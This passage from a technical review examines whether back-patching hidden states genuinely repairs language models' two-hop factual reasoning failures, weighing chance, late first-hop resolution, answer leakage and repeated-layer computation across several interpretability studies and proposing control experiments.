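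How close the model was to the right answer also matters. If Yoko Ono was already the second-highest-scoring name, almost any disturbance that weakens the leading name could put her first. Such a repair wouldn't be pure luck, because the model had already given her name a high score, but it wouldn't show that the model needed a second pass through its lower layers.

### Evidence against pure chance

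The calculation overstates how many failures chance would repair, because the pairs are not independent. The states after layers 14 and 15 differ by only one layer's update, so writing either into layer 6 will usually lead to the same answer. If the 496 pairs amounted to 50 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, they would repair only 5% of failures. Matching the reported 41% would take a chance of about 1% per attempt.

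The search would also repair fewer questions by accident if the chance varied between questions. Suppose the average accident rate is still 0.1%, but only a tenth of the questions can benefit, each with a 1% chance per pair. The search would then repair nearly all of those questions and none of the others, so the repair rate would be 10% instead of 39%.

The reported repair rates don't rise with the number of layer pairs, as they should if each pair had the same chance of producing a right answer by accident in every model. LLaMA 2 13B has 780 pairs and LLaMA 2 7B has 496, yet the larger model has the lower repair rate at both positions. With a shared accident rate, LLaMA 3 70B should have come close to 100%. These results rule out a single accident rate for all models, but they don't rule out luck, because an accident rate in the 13B model about half that in the 7B model would explain the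 difference between them at the first-hop position.

The heat maps are better evidence. The successful patches cluster in different regions of the grid for the two positions, whereas accidental successes would be spread evenly if they were equally likely at every pair of layers. Some clustering would occur even if the content of the patch didn't matter, because a patch into one of the top layers changes too little to correct anything. But that doesn't readily explain why moving a hidden state a short way among the lower layers works best at the first-hop position, while moving it a long way down works best at the last position.

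Counting the successful pairs for each question would be an easy further check. If each of the 496 pairs independently had a 0.1% chance of succeeding by accident, about three quarters of the repaired questions would have exactly one successful pair. If most had dozens, independent accidents could not explain the repairs. Biran and colleagues report how the successes are distributed over the layers, but not how many pairs succeed for each question.

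### What the 100% on right answers means

Biran and colleagues report a 100% success rate on questions the models had already answered correctly. This is weak evidence about whether back-patching does harm, because a question counts as a success if even one pair of layers leaves the answer right.

The search almost always includes a pair of layers that is nearly harmless. In a 32-layer model, for example, copying the state at "Imagine" from layer 31 into layer 30 can influence the last position only through attention in the top two layers. Even if every pair broke nine out of ten right answers, independently of the others, the chance that all 496 pairs would break a given right answer is about 2 in 10²³. The 100% figure therefore can't distinguish between a typical back-patch being harmless and being very harmful.

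Anyone who applied a single pair to every question would need to know which it was. Let *w* be the share of questions that the model gets wrong, *R* the share of those that the pair repairs, and *B* the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

$$wR-(1-w)B$$

If a model gets 60% of its questions wrong, a pair of layers that repairs 10% of the wrong answers and breaks 20% of the right ones lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but it would still look useful if tested only on the questions the model got wrong.

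### A search with noise as the control

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) compares a search over back-patches with a search over random disturbances, but it studies errors of context rather than failed two-hop answers. In one task, the prompt mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia were added to make the task harder. The paper's explanation resembles the view that the first hop is resolved too late. It proposes that the model processes the question using its hidden state at "bank" before it has worked out which kind of bank it is.

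There were two questions about each prompt, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and the model had to answer both correctly. A patch that only pushes the model towards "yes" therefore can't succeed. On ambiguous words such as "bank", Gemma 2 9B started at 50% accuracy, and searching for the best layers for each pair of questions raised this by more than 30 percentage points.

The control added random noise to the state at the same word. It covered every second layer in the lower half of the model, with two strengths of noise and ten random draws of each, for about 200 attempts per pair of questions. The noise raised accuracy only slightly, far less than back-patching did.

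The result is evidence against the idea that any long search will find right answers. But the noise was weak, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of the size of each number in the vector, while a back-patch replaces the whole vector. The control therefore rules out only lucky answers caused by small disturbances, and most patches in the search probably caused larger ones.

Lepori and colleagues also tested each pair of layers on its own. Many pairs improved accuracy modestly, but none by nearly as much as the search, and copying late states into the earliest layers regularly lowered accuracy. They infer that different questions may need different layers. A search that succeeded by luck would produce the same pattern, since the pair that happened to work would vary from question to question.

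Back-patching still helps somewhat without a search for each question. The gains on image tasks in *Same Task, Different Circuits* came from a fixed choice of layers, and a similar patch on text prompts gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases. The text control isn't quite fair, because the models were already more accurate on text and had less room to improve. Auto-Patch also improved accuracy on two-hop questions without such a search, but Jan and colleagues didn't include a control patch.

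### When random vectors work as well as real states

Larger disturbances can correct a surprising number of answers. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, gave models school maths problems along with misleading material, such as a distracting riddle or worked examples with wrong answers. The test included only problems that the model solved without this material and got wrong with it. Tai then copied a hidden state from the run without the misleading material into the same layer of the misled run, at the position from which the model generates its first token.

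Tai chose the layer using one set of problems, then tested that same layer on others. On the test problems, Tai also tried inserting a random vector with a matching spread of values, a vector of zeros, and a real state from a different layer. The table shows how often each patch restored the right answer.

| Model and misleading material | Problems | Real state | Random vector | Zeros | Real state from another layer |
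|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, riddle | 100 | 45% | 42% | 31% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, riddle | 100 | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong examples | 100 | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, wrong examples | 22 | 45% | 36% to 50% | 41% | 14% |

With the riddles, a random vector containing no information about the problem did about as well as the real state. The real state had a clear advantage only in Llama 3 8B with wrong examples, where the share of answers it restored was 18 percentage points higher (95% interval 8 to 28).

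These rates are much higher than should be expected from a random patch on a two-hop question. Tai's models wrote out their working after the patch, so any patch that diverted them from the misleading approach gave them a chance to solve a problem they could already solve. A model that has to name Lennon's wife immediately can't work out the answer in writing after the patch.

A simple proof in the same paper does apply to back-patching. Two models can respond identically to real states at every layer, while random vectors work as well as real states in one model and not at all in the other. No analysis of the real patches alone can distinguish these models. The repair rates and heat maps that Biran and colleagues published can't distinguish them either, so however detailed they are, they can't replace a control.

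### Back-patching with a control patch

The weekday test in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* asked which day results from two successive shifts. As a control for the back-patch, Serval used the same two layers but inserted the state from another prompt with a different answer.

The table covers the two best of the 78 pairs that Serval screened. The first two rows give accuracy with the real patch and with the control. The last two rows give the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

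| Run | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 prompts used for the screening | 36.7% against 29.0% | 33.3% against 31.9% |
| Second run, 420 prompts | 38.8% against 36.0% | 40.0% against 31.2% |
| Third run, the original 210 prompts | +7.6 (2.9 to 12.4) | +1.4 (−2.4 to 5.2) |
| Third run, 420 new prompts | +8.6 (5.0 to 12.1) | −1.0 (−4.5 to 2.4) |

Serval concludes that the effects are unstable, because every run had a pair that beat its control, but not always the same pair. It also concludes that effects of this size are "not a reliable signal" of where the model computes the second hop.

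That is a fair summary of the series as a whole, but one pair did better than the other. Copying layer 16 into layer 13 beat the control in all four rows, and both reported intervals exclude zero. However, the advantage was only 2.8 points in the second run, and two of the four rows use the prompts on which Serval had selected the pair. Copying layer 19 into layer 10 beat the control by 8.8 points in the second run but did slightly worse than the control on the 420 new prompts in the third.

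If the second run's interval was about as wide as the third's, the choice of prompts can't explain that large a swing. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the states used for the control, but Serval doesn't say what.

The appendix with these results doesn't name the model, but it is almost certainly SmolLM3-3B-Base, which Serval used for the behavioural tests. Taking every third of its 36 layers gives about 78 pairs. The only other language model in the study has 28 layers, which would give at most 55.

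Weekday arithmetic has only seven possible answers, so a random answer is far more likely to be right than on a factual question. If each patch replaced a wrong answer with one of the other six days at random, a search over 78 pairs of layers would repair almost every failure. Serval avoided this problem by testing each pair on all the prompts, so the figures are accuracies, not repair rates for composition failures.

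The retested layers may also have been a poor place to look for large effects. On prompts with a single shift, inserting a state that represented another day did not change SmolLM3's answer before layer 22, and both retested pairs lie entirely below that layer.

A small advantage for one fixed pair of layers shows that most of the accuracy after a patch can remain when the inserted state comes from the wrong prompt. It doesn't refute the much higher repair rates of Biran and colleagues, who chose a pair for each question.

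### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most direct test would repeat the search by Biran and colleagues with unrelated states. For each composition failure, the experimenters would choose one other question with a different answer, record its hidden states, and write them into the original question's run at all 496 pairs of layers. This control search would have as many attempts as the real one, and attempts at neighbouring pairs of layers would be about as similar to each other as in the real search. If real states repaired 41% of failures and unrelated states repaired 35%, the search itself would account for most of the repairs. If unrelated states repaired only 5%, chance would explain few of them.

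The choice of unrelated state affects what the comparison measures. A state from another question about a spouse may still lead the model to name a spouse, which could help. A state from a question about a currency wouldn't help in that way, and a random vector of the same size wouldn't resemble a normal hidden state. Testing all three would show whether a repair depends on the particular question, on the relation, or only on disturbing the model's computation.

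A second test would measure the fixed-pair rate by choosing the pair on one set of questions and testing it on new questions about different entities, with the same controls. Serval's intervals suggest that about 400 questions would be enough to detect a difference of four or five percentage points.

This test should include questions the model already answers correctly, to count how many of those answers the patch makes wrong. Serval did this for a different edit, which used a fitted formula to shift the day represented in the hidden state. On 420 two-step prompts, the edit corrected 23 to 73 wrong answers, depending on the layer, but made 94 to 119 correct answers wrong.

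Neither test could replace the other. If each question needs its own pair of layers, as Lepori and colleagues suggest, no fixed pair will repair many new failures, even if the search's repairs are genuine. Only the control search could then distinguish genuine repairs from lucky ones.

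## Whether the first hop comes later in wrong answers

A control search could show that back-patching repairs are genuine without showing why the answers were wrong. Researchers can also test the idea that the first hop is resolved too late without repairing any answers. If a model fails the Imagine question because it identifies Lennon too late, Lennon should appear at a later layer in wrong answers than in right ones.

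The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) lists as a discovery that "many failures stem from delayed resolution of the first hop". Biran and colleagues write that the first hop generally resolves at higher layers when the model answers wrongly, but their averages show this clearly in only some of the models. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first decoded the bridge entity at t1, and the percentage of questions in which it decoded the entity at all.

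| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Delay in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 (56%) | 9.1 (41%) | 0.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 (49%) | 7.4 (48%) | −0.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 (46%) | 11.9 (46%) | 3.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 (63%) | 29.2 (57%) | 2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 (75%) | 4.9 (78%) | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 (73%) | 6.3 (61%) | 1.3 |

In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appears clearly later in wrong answers than in correct ones, by three of the model's 32 layers. The delay is smaller relative to depth in LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B, and the two Llama 2 models have almost none. In Pythia 6.9B, which has the highest repair rate, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in wrong answers.

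Biran and colleagues give no margins of error. Each LLaMA 3 8B average covers about 170 questions, so a gap of three layers is probably not noise, but gaps of a few tenths of a layer easily could be.

Across the six models, the delay has almost no correlation with the repair rate at t1 (about −0.04). This is only weak evidence against the late-resolution view, because it compares models rather than individual questions, and the models also differ in depth, training and the number of layer pairs available to search. Within Pythia 6.9B, the repaired failures could still be the ones in which the model resolved the bridge entity late.

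### What the averages can hide

Each average covers only the questions in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity, which excludes about 207 of the 351 failures in LLaMA 2 7B. In some of these, the bridge entity may emerge too late or too faintly to decode, and leaving them out would hide a delay. In others, Patchscopes may have missed an entity that was there. This is less of a worry for LLaMA 3 8B, where Patchscopes decoded the entity equally often for right and wrong answers.

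Accidental matches in shallow layers also affect the averages. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA 3 8B's correct two-hop answers. Discarding the 90% of decoded texts least similar to the questions raised this average by 1.7 layers, to 6.3. That increase is larger than the gap between right and wrong answers in four of the six models above.

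An average delay of three layers can also arise from very different patterns. Every failure in LLaMA 3 8B might be about three layers late, or the bridge entity might appear at layer 9 in 85% of the failures and at layer 28 in the other 15%, which gives the same average. In the second case, lateness would be a serious problem for about one failure in seven and irrelevant to the rest.

The right and wrong answers may also come from different kinds of question. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on tasks such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish or giving the birth year of a film's director. When they pooled the tasks, the intermediate result (the antonym or the director) showed up much more clearly when the model answered correctly than when it didn't. When they separated the tasks, it also showed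 up clearly in many cases where the model answered wrongly. They think the pooled difference probably comes from imbalances in the data.

The antonym was visible in nearly every correct translation, but the director was almost never visible, even when the model gave the right year. A comparison of right and wrong answers pooled across tasks therefore partly measures which tasks the model gets right more often.

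Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how strongly the intermediate result appeared, not when, but timings could mislead in the same way. Suppose a song's performer always appears at layer 6 and a book's author at layer 12, whether or not the final answer is right. If songs make up half of the right answers but only a quarter of the wrong ones, and books the rest, the average layer is 9 for right answers and 10.5 for wrong ones. The first hop would seem to come 1.5 layers later in wrong answers, even though it comes no later for either type of question when the model fails. Biran and colleagues limited the number of questions for each type of bridge entity, which helps, but they don't report matching the right and wrong answers by relation.

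### When information leaves the first-hop position

Biran and colleagues found a second timing difference, in the transfer from t1 to t2. In five of the six models, they first detected information leaving t1 at an earlier layer when the answer was wrong. The table shows these layers alongside those at which Patchscopes first decoded the two entities at t2. Each cell gives the average for right answers, then for wrong ones.

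| Model | Information first leaves t1 | Bridge entity at t2 | Answer entity at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.8, 8.1 | 15.3, 16.4 | 16.2, 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 15.5, 17.0 | 18.2, 17.9 | 16.9, 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 10.2, 7.5 | 14.3, 15.3 | 13.5, 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 29.1, 20.1 | 35.2, 34.5 | 30.7, 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.9, 8.1 | 11.4, 9.2 | 14.1, 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 11.2, 9.3 | 12.2, 12.9 | 13.5, 17.2 |

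Taken at face value, the first column suggests that the transfer happens too early in wrong answers, which is a different fault from a late first hop. In LLaMA 2 7B's right answers, information leaves t1 about four layers after the bridge entity appears there. In wrong answers, it leaves about one layer before the entity appears in LLaMA 2 7B, and about nine layers before in LLaMA 3 70B. The last position would then be receiving information from "Imagine" before the state there represented Lennon.

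But the comparison used a stricter test for right answers than for wrong ones. When Biran and colleagues blocked attention from t2 to t1, they counted a block on a right answer only if the model no longer gave the correct answer, but they counted a block on a wrong answer if the text changed at all. For example, a change from the wrong answer "Cynthia Lennon" to "Cynthia Powell", her maiden name, counted, but a change from the right answer "Yoko Ono, an artist" to "Yoko Ono, a singer" did not.

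Blocking the low layers also removes information unrelated to Lennon, such as the fact that "Imagine" is a song, which will often change a word or two. The looser criterion would therefore tend to yield earlier layers for wrong answers even if the model processed both groups the same way.

The layers in the first column come from whichever of three methods gave the earliest sign of a transfer. One of these methods looks for the bridge entity at t2 with Patchscopes, using the same criterion for right and wrong answers. By that method, shown in the second column, the bridge entity appears later for wrong answers in three models and earlier in three. The difference exceeds about one layer only in Pythia 6.9B. The blocking test uses different criteria for right and wrong answers, which probably explains much of the large shifts in the first column, of up to nine layers. Repeating that test and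 counting only changes in the name the model gives, for both groups, would show how much.

*Back Attention* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that when LLaMA 2 7B answers wrongly, the last position draws on the bridge entity's position around layer 28. The two results may be compatible, because blocking identifies the earliest layers at which transferring any information matters, while *Back Attention* traced where the wrong name gets most of its support and used questions with a different word order.

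The answer entity shows the largest delays, about four to five layers in both LLaMA 3 models and Pythia 12B. These delays don't help to choose between the accounts, because under any of them, the right answer would emerge late when the model fails to give it.

Biran and colleagues also write that models seem to extract the answer earlier when they fail. In three models, the feed-forward updates at t2 do start to favour the model's eventual output earlier in wrong answers than in correct ones, but in the other three they start later.

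### A longer delay at the last position

Yao and colleagues found a much larger delay by separating "inconsistent" failures, in which the model can use the same bridge entity in another two-hop question, from "incorrect" ones, in which it can't. The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first found each item.

| Model and item | Right answers | Inconsistent failures | Incorrect failures |
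|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B: bridge entity at t1 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B: bridge entity at t2 | 13.2 | 9.8 | 21.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B: second relation at t2 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B: answer entity at t2 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: bridge entity at t1 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: bridge entity at t2 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: second relation at t2 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
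| Qwen2.5 7B: answer entity at t2 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 11.4 |

When LLaMA 3 8B answers incorrectly, the bridge entity appears at the last position (t2) around layer 21, eight layers later than in correct answers. That leaves 11 layers for the second hop instead of 19, and it is after layer 18.8, where the answer normally becomes decodable. The second relation still appears at about its usual layer, so the delay is specific to the bridge entity. This delay fits the late-resolution view much better than the small differences at t1 do, because t2 is where the model is supposed to look up Lennon's wife.

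Qwen2.5 7B fits this pattern less well. When it answers incorrectly, the bridge entity appears at layer 13.5 of 28, which is late for this model but still about three layers before the answer normally becomes decodable.

Even in LLaMA 3 8B, most of the delay arises after the first hop. The model identifies the bridge entity, such as Lennon, only about two layers late at t1, so the other six layers or so of delay must arise as the information moves to t2, the last position.

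The delay also applies to few of the failures. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t2 in fewer than a fifth of the incorrect failures, or about a tenth of all the failures studied in each model. In most of the rest of the incorrect failures, the entity never showed up at t2, so it is impossible to say whether it was late or absent. In LLaMA 3 8B's inconsistent failures, the bridge entity arrived more than three layers earlier than in correct answers.

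Combining the two kinds of failure would hide the delay in LLaMA 3 8B. The average for all failures, weighted by the number of questions in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t2, is about layer 12.8, slightly earlier than the 13.2 for right answers. The averages Biran and colleagues report could hide a similar mixture.

### When "too late" doesn't mean later than usual

A model could fail because the first hop comes too late even if it comes no later than in right answers. For a question *q*, let $b_q$ be the layer at which the bridge entity becomes available for the second hop, and $s_q$ the last layer from which the model can still retrieve the second fact. On the late-resolution view, the model fails when

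$$b_q \geq s_q$$

A failure can come from a high $b_q$ or a low $s_q$. If questions differ only in where the second fact is stored, the timing of the first hop won't differ between right and wrong answers. In the Llama 2 models, the first hop doesn't come later in wrong answers. This counts against an unusually late first hop as the cause of failures, but it doesn't rule out that the models run out of useful layers.

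In the small model studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, accuracy improved without the first hop happening earlier. The logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5 of 8, and this layer stayed the same after an early stage of memorisation. Accuracy later rose to about 100% on new questions whose two facts had both appeared in two-hop training questions.

Among the multimodal models in *Too Late to Recall*, those that recognise a pictured entity late do lose more factual accuracy. The three LLaVA-type models that the study examined in detail recognise the entity late, and they answered 36% to 44% fewer factual questions correctly than the text-only models they were built from. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognise it early and answered at most 7% fewer correctly. But this again compares different models, which also differ in many other ways, including how much training on images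 they had.

Back-patching repaired only 13% of the LLaVA-type models' failures on average, although a late first hop is the kind of problem it should correct. Copying early feed-forward outputs from the text-only model repaired 35% at well-chosen positions and 16% at random ones. The back-patch used one fixed set of layers for each model, so the 13% isn't comparable with results from a search over all layer pairs. In two of the three models, the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, which may be too low to contain a well-formed entity.

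### The missing test

The late-resolution view is about individual questions, so it should be tested question by question. Researchers would record the layer at which the bridge entity appears for each question, then check whether a later appearance makes the model more likely to fail and, when it does fail, makes back-patching more likely to repair the answer. Comparing questions with the same two relations would avoid the problem that Khandelwal and Pavlick found. Questions for which the bridge entity never appears should form a separate group.

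No published study appears to have tested whether the first hop comes later in wrong answers. Lepori and colleagues came closest, in a study of ambiguous words such as "bank". They identified a critical window of layers and found that the model had adapted the ambiguous word less well to its context in the questions it got wrong. This links poor processing of an earlier word to wrong answers, but the study did not test two-hop facts.

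Biran and colleagues already had most of the necessary data, because they ran Patchscopes and back-patching on the same failures. In LLaMA 2 7B, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity at t1 in about 144 of the 351 failures, and back-patching at t1 also repaired 144. The two groups could overlap completely or not at all.

The view also predicts which layers should work for each question. The source layer should be no lower than $b_q$, so that the copied state contains the bridge entity, and the target layer should be below $s_q$, so that the model can still retrieve the second fact. Researchers could estimate $s_q$ by inserting a state that represents Lennon into "The spouse of x is" at successive layers and finding the last one that still produces "Yoko Ono". If many successful patches came from layers below $b_q$, or if back-patching repaired failures with an early first hop just as often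 as those with a late one, a late first hop would not explain the repairs well.

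## Whether the repair supplies the bridge entity, the answer or more computation

Even if back-patching worked best on the questions for which Lennon appears late, that wouldn't establish what the copied state contributes. The state at "is" after layer 30 may represent Lennon, Yoko Ono or neither, and copying it into layer 5 sends it through 25 layers a second time. A successful patch could deliver the bridge entity, Lennon, to layers that can retrieve his wife's name. It could strengthen the answer, if the model had found Ono but was about to output another name. Or it could just give the model more computation, whatever the state contains.

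### What each explanation predicts

| What the patch supplies | Layers that should work | Positions that should work | Effect of a state from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity | Source after Lennon appears, target low enough to leave layers that retrieve spouses | t1, t2, or a copy from t1 to t2 | The model names the spouse of that question's bridge entity |
| The answer | Source after Ono appears, target less important | Mainly t2 | The model gives that question's own answer |
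| More processing | Any pair that repeats enough useful layers | Any, or all at once | No repair, because the extra processing went into the other question |

The layers at which back-patching worked for Biran and colleagues only weakly separate the three explanations. At t2, a patch from layer 30 to layer 5 copies a state recorded after both Lennon and Ono would usually have appeared, and it also adds many layers of computation. At t1, most successful patches came from low source layers, such as layer 10 of 40. That is early for the final answer to have appeared, so the bridge entity or extra computation better explains these repairs.

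The usual control, copying in a state from an unrelated question, doesn't isolate the effect of extra processing either. When the experimenter copies the Imagine question's own state from layer 14 into layer 6, layers 7 to 14 process that question twice. A state from a question about Japan's currency has also been through layers 7 to 14, but only as part of processing the currency question. If copying that state repairs nothing, the Imagine state could still have worked because it supplied Lennon, because it supplied Ono, or because it gave the layers a second pass on the right question.

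### Answers the model had already found

Biran and colleagues could decode the right answer at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failures. A patch there could work without performing the second hop, because the copied state may already contain the answer. The table lists these percentages beside the repair rates at the same position. The last column gives the lowest and highest overlap that the two percentages allow.

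| Model | Failures with the answer decodable at t2 | Failures repaired by a patch at t2 | Share of repairs that could have had a decodable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 47% | 42% | 0% to 100% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 33% | 36% | 0% to 91% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 40% | 47% | 0% to 85% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 50% | 58% | 14% to 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 65% | 56% | 38% to 100% |
| Pythia 12B | 52% | 62% | 22% to 84% |

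Every model has enough decodable answers to account for at least 84% of the repairs, but in half of the models those answers might account for none.

Across the six models, those with more decodable answers have higher repair rates at t2, with a correlation of about 0.75. But the correlation with repairs at t1 is higher, about 0.91, although a patch at t1 doesn't copy the state in which Patchscopes found the answer. Some models probably respond more readily to any kind of patching, and six models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

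Patchscopes may decode an answer that the model had not finished working out, because it tries every target layer. When the target layer is below the source layer, the decoding run puts the hidden state through extra layers, much as a back-patch does. Counting only answers decoded with the target at or above the source would give better evidence that the model had already found Ono, because the state then gets no more layers than it had left in the original run.

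The appendix to *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* shows how much a patch can achieve when the state does carry the answer. Serval gave SmolLM3 two-hop prompts about weekdays. For each one, he copied the last-position state from a one-hop prompt with the same correct answer into the two-hop run. Patching at layer 28 of 36 or later raised accuracy from 32% to 94–96%. When an irrelevant sentence preceded the question, patching raised accuracy from 9% to 70%.

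SmolLM3 answers 96% of ordinary one-hop prompts correctly, so the patched run did little more than repeat the one-hop answer. A patch can therefore supply an answer without any reasoning, and higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the patched run combined two facts.

Serval's states came from prompts that the model nearly always answers correctly, but a back-patch copies a state from the run that produced the wrong answer. If that state contains Ono, it probably also contains the name that outscored her. For the repair to work, the repeated layers must then raise Ono's score above the other name's, so strengthening the answer also depends on extra computation.

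The target layers that work also differ. Serval's answer-carrying states worked near the top of the network. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted a state as the subject of a second fact, early to middle layers worked best and late ones poorly. This would make sense if the model uses further layers to retrieve a fact about a subject but only has to pass a finished answer to the output. The successful back-patches at t2 went mostly into low layers, so they look more like inserting a subject. The comparison is loose because Serval inserted each state at the layer it came from, and a late state that carries the answer might also work if inserted at layer 5.

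Serval's fitted formula for shifting the represented day was meant to supply the second step directly. Where the model had wrongly answered with the intermediate day, the formula corrected 13% of the answers at layer 28, 55% at layer 31 and 42% at layer 34. But a cruder edit, which moved the state from the average for one answer to the average for another, corrected 51% to 58%. The formula may therefore have worked mainly by changing which day the model was about to output.

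### Running the same layers again

If extra processing helps regardless of what the state contains, it should also help on tasks that have no bridge entity. Several studies have tested this by running a block of layers more than once in an unmodified model. This repeats the layers at every position in the prompt, unlike a back-patch.

The difference affects what the last position can read. The table compares a patch from layer 14 into layer 6 with a loop over layers 7 to 14, and shows what information is available to layer 7 at t2.

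| Run | State at t2 when it enters layer 7 | State at t1 that t2 can read there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | After layer 6 | After layer 6 |
| Back-patch at t1 | After layer 6 | After layer 14 |
| Back-patch at t2 | After layer 14 | After layer 6 |
| Second pass of the loop | After layer 14 | After layer 14 |

If the state at t1 first represents Lennon after layer 10, layer 7 can copy information about him from t1 to t2 in the second pass of the loop. A back-patch at t2 doesn't change the state at t1, so that information can't be copied from t1 to t2 before layer 11. A loop might therefore repair failures that neither back-patch can. But it also changes the states at all the other words, so it can do damage in more ways.

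Plain loops mostly reduce accuracy. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers three times in Gemma 2 2B, trying every choice of first and last layer. The unmodified model scored 68.75% on WinoGrande, a test of which of two things a pronoun refers to. Every plain loop lowered the score, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that a loop gives layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

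Lys and colleagues then averaged the looped states with the model's normal state at that point. Three ways of doing this gave 68.98%, 69.06% and 69.53%. Replacing the loop's contribution with random noise of the same size gave 68.51%. These differences are in the direction that useful extra processing would produce, but they are tiny. The best gain is about ten questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, and they had chosen the looped layers on the same benchmark.

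With those layers fixed, the averaged loops raised Gemma 2 2B's score on school maths problems from 25.0% to between 26.0% and 26.4%. In LLaMA 3 8B, which Biran and colleagues also back-patched, the version that scored highest on WinoGrande raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on three.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found the same contrast. With six plain passes through a block, average accuracy over 16 tasks fell by 17.7 percentage points to 37.9%. Their remedy was to take smaller steps. If running the block once turns a state *h* into *g*(*h*), each of *K* passes moves the state only one *K*th of the way there:

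$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{g(h) - h}{K}$$

These smaller steps are meant to reach the same end point as one normal pass, but more accurately. A back-patch instead takes a state that has already passed through the layers and sends it through them again at full strength.

A version of this method improved 27 of 45 combinations of model and benchmark by more than 0.3 points. The gains were largest on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests, up to 2.64 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If repetition mainly helps models recall facts, it could repair some two-hop answers without helping the models combine facts.

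The effect of repeating layers depends heavily on how many are repeated. In a smaller Qwen3 model, Chen and colleagues found that repeating the middle four layers in small steps raised the 16-task average by 0.55 points, while repeating six layers lowered it by 0.82 points and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7. A back-patch from layer 30 into layer 5 repeats 25 layers at full strength, but at only one position.

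The benefit of repeating layers is uncertain when models write out their reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, repeated nine of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B without further training. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on school maths (p = 0.06) and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder maths problems (p = 0.74), but neither gain is statistically significant. Extra layers are also less necessary when a model can write out its steps.

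Training can prepare a model for having its layers repeated, even if no layers are repeated during training. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) studied models that began training with few layers and gained more through duplication of the middle ones. Repeating a block of middle layers in the finished models raised their accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two. One such task, which is close to a two-hop question with its facts in the prompt, is to find the value of c given that a = 3, b = 8, c = a and d = b. Because the duplicated layers start out identical, they may remain better suited to each other's outputs than the layers of an ordinary model.

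Together, these studies are strong evidence against the idea that running layers again helps in itself. Extra processing may still play a part in back-patching, because each study used a fixed block of layers for all questions and measured overall accuracy, whereas Biran and colleagues searched separately for a pair of layers that repaired each failure. Li and colleagues found on maths questions that such a search can produce large gains even without a bridge entity.

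Auto-Patch comes closest to a plain loop on two-hop questions, and it raised accuracy by about five points. Repetition may help more on two-hop questions than on most tasks, but without a control patch this is only a guess.

### Swapping the bridge entity

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly when the inserted state represents someone other than Lennon. After back-patching repairs a failure on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the experimenter would replace the back-patched state with one from the last position of another prompt, keeping the same source and target layers. The table gives the expected outputs for three such prompts.

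| Prompt that supplies the state | Entity it represents | Output if the patch supplies a bridge entity | Output if the patch supplies an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The author of In His Own Write is" | John Lennon | Yoko Ono | John Lennon |
| "The performer of Single Ladies is" | Beyoncé | Jay-Z | Beyoncé |
| "The author of Grapefruit is" | Yoko Ono | John Lennon | Yoko Ono |

The Beyoncé prompt is the most informative. Neither prompt mentions Jay-Z, so the model would be unlikely to name him unless it used the inserted state as the subject of "spouse". If only the question's own state repaired the answer and none of the three had a predictable effect, extra processing would become a more likely explanation. The Ono prompt would work better with a relation that isn't symmetric, such as a country's capital, because a model that fails the Imagine question may answer "John Lennon" anyway.

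Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, ran this kind of swap on questions that their model, an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts, could answer. They took the state for the bridge entity from one two-hop question and inserted it at the same layer and position in another question with a different second relation. They counted a success only if the model applied the new question's second relation to the inserted entity, not if it gave the first question's answer.

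The swap worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. The second relation came later in the prompt, so the inserted state could not already contain the model's eventual answer. The source and target layers were the same, so no layer ran twice. So in this model, supplying a bridge entity was enough to determine the answer.

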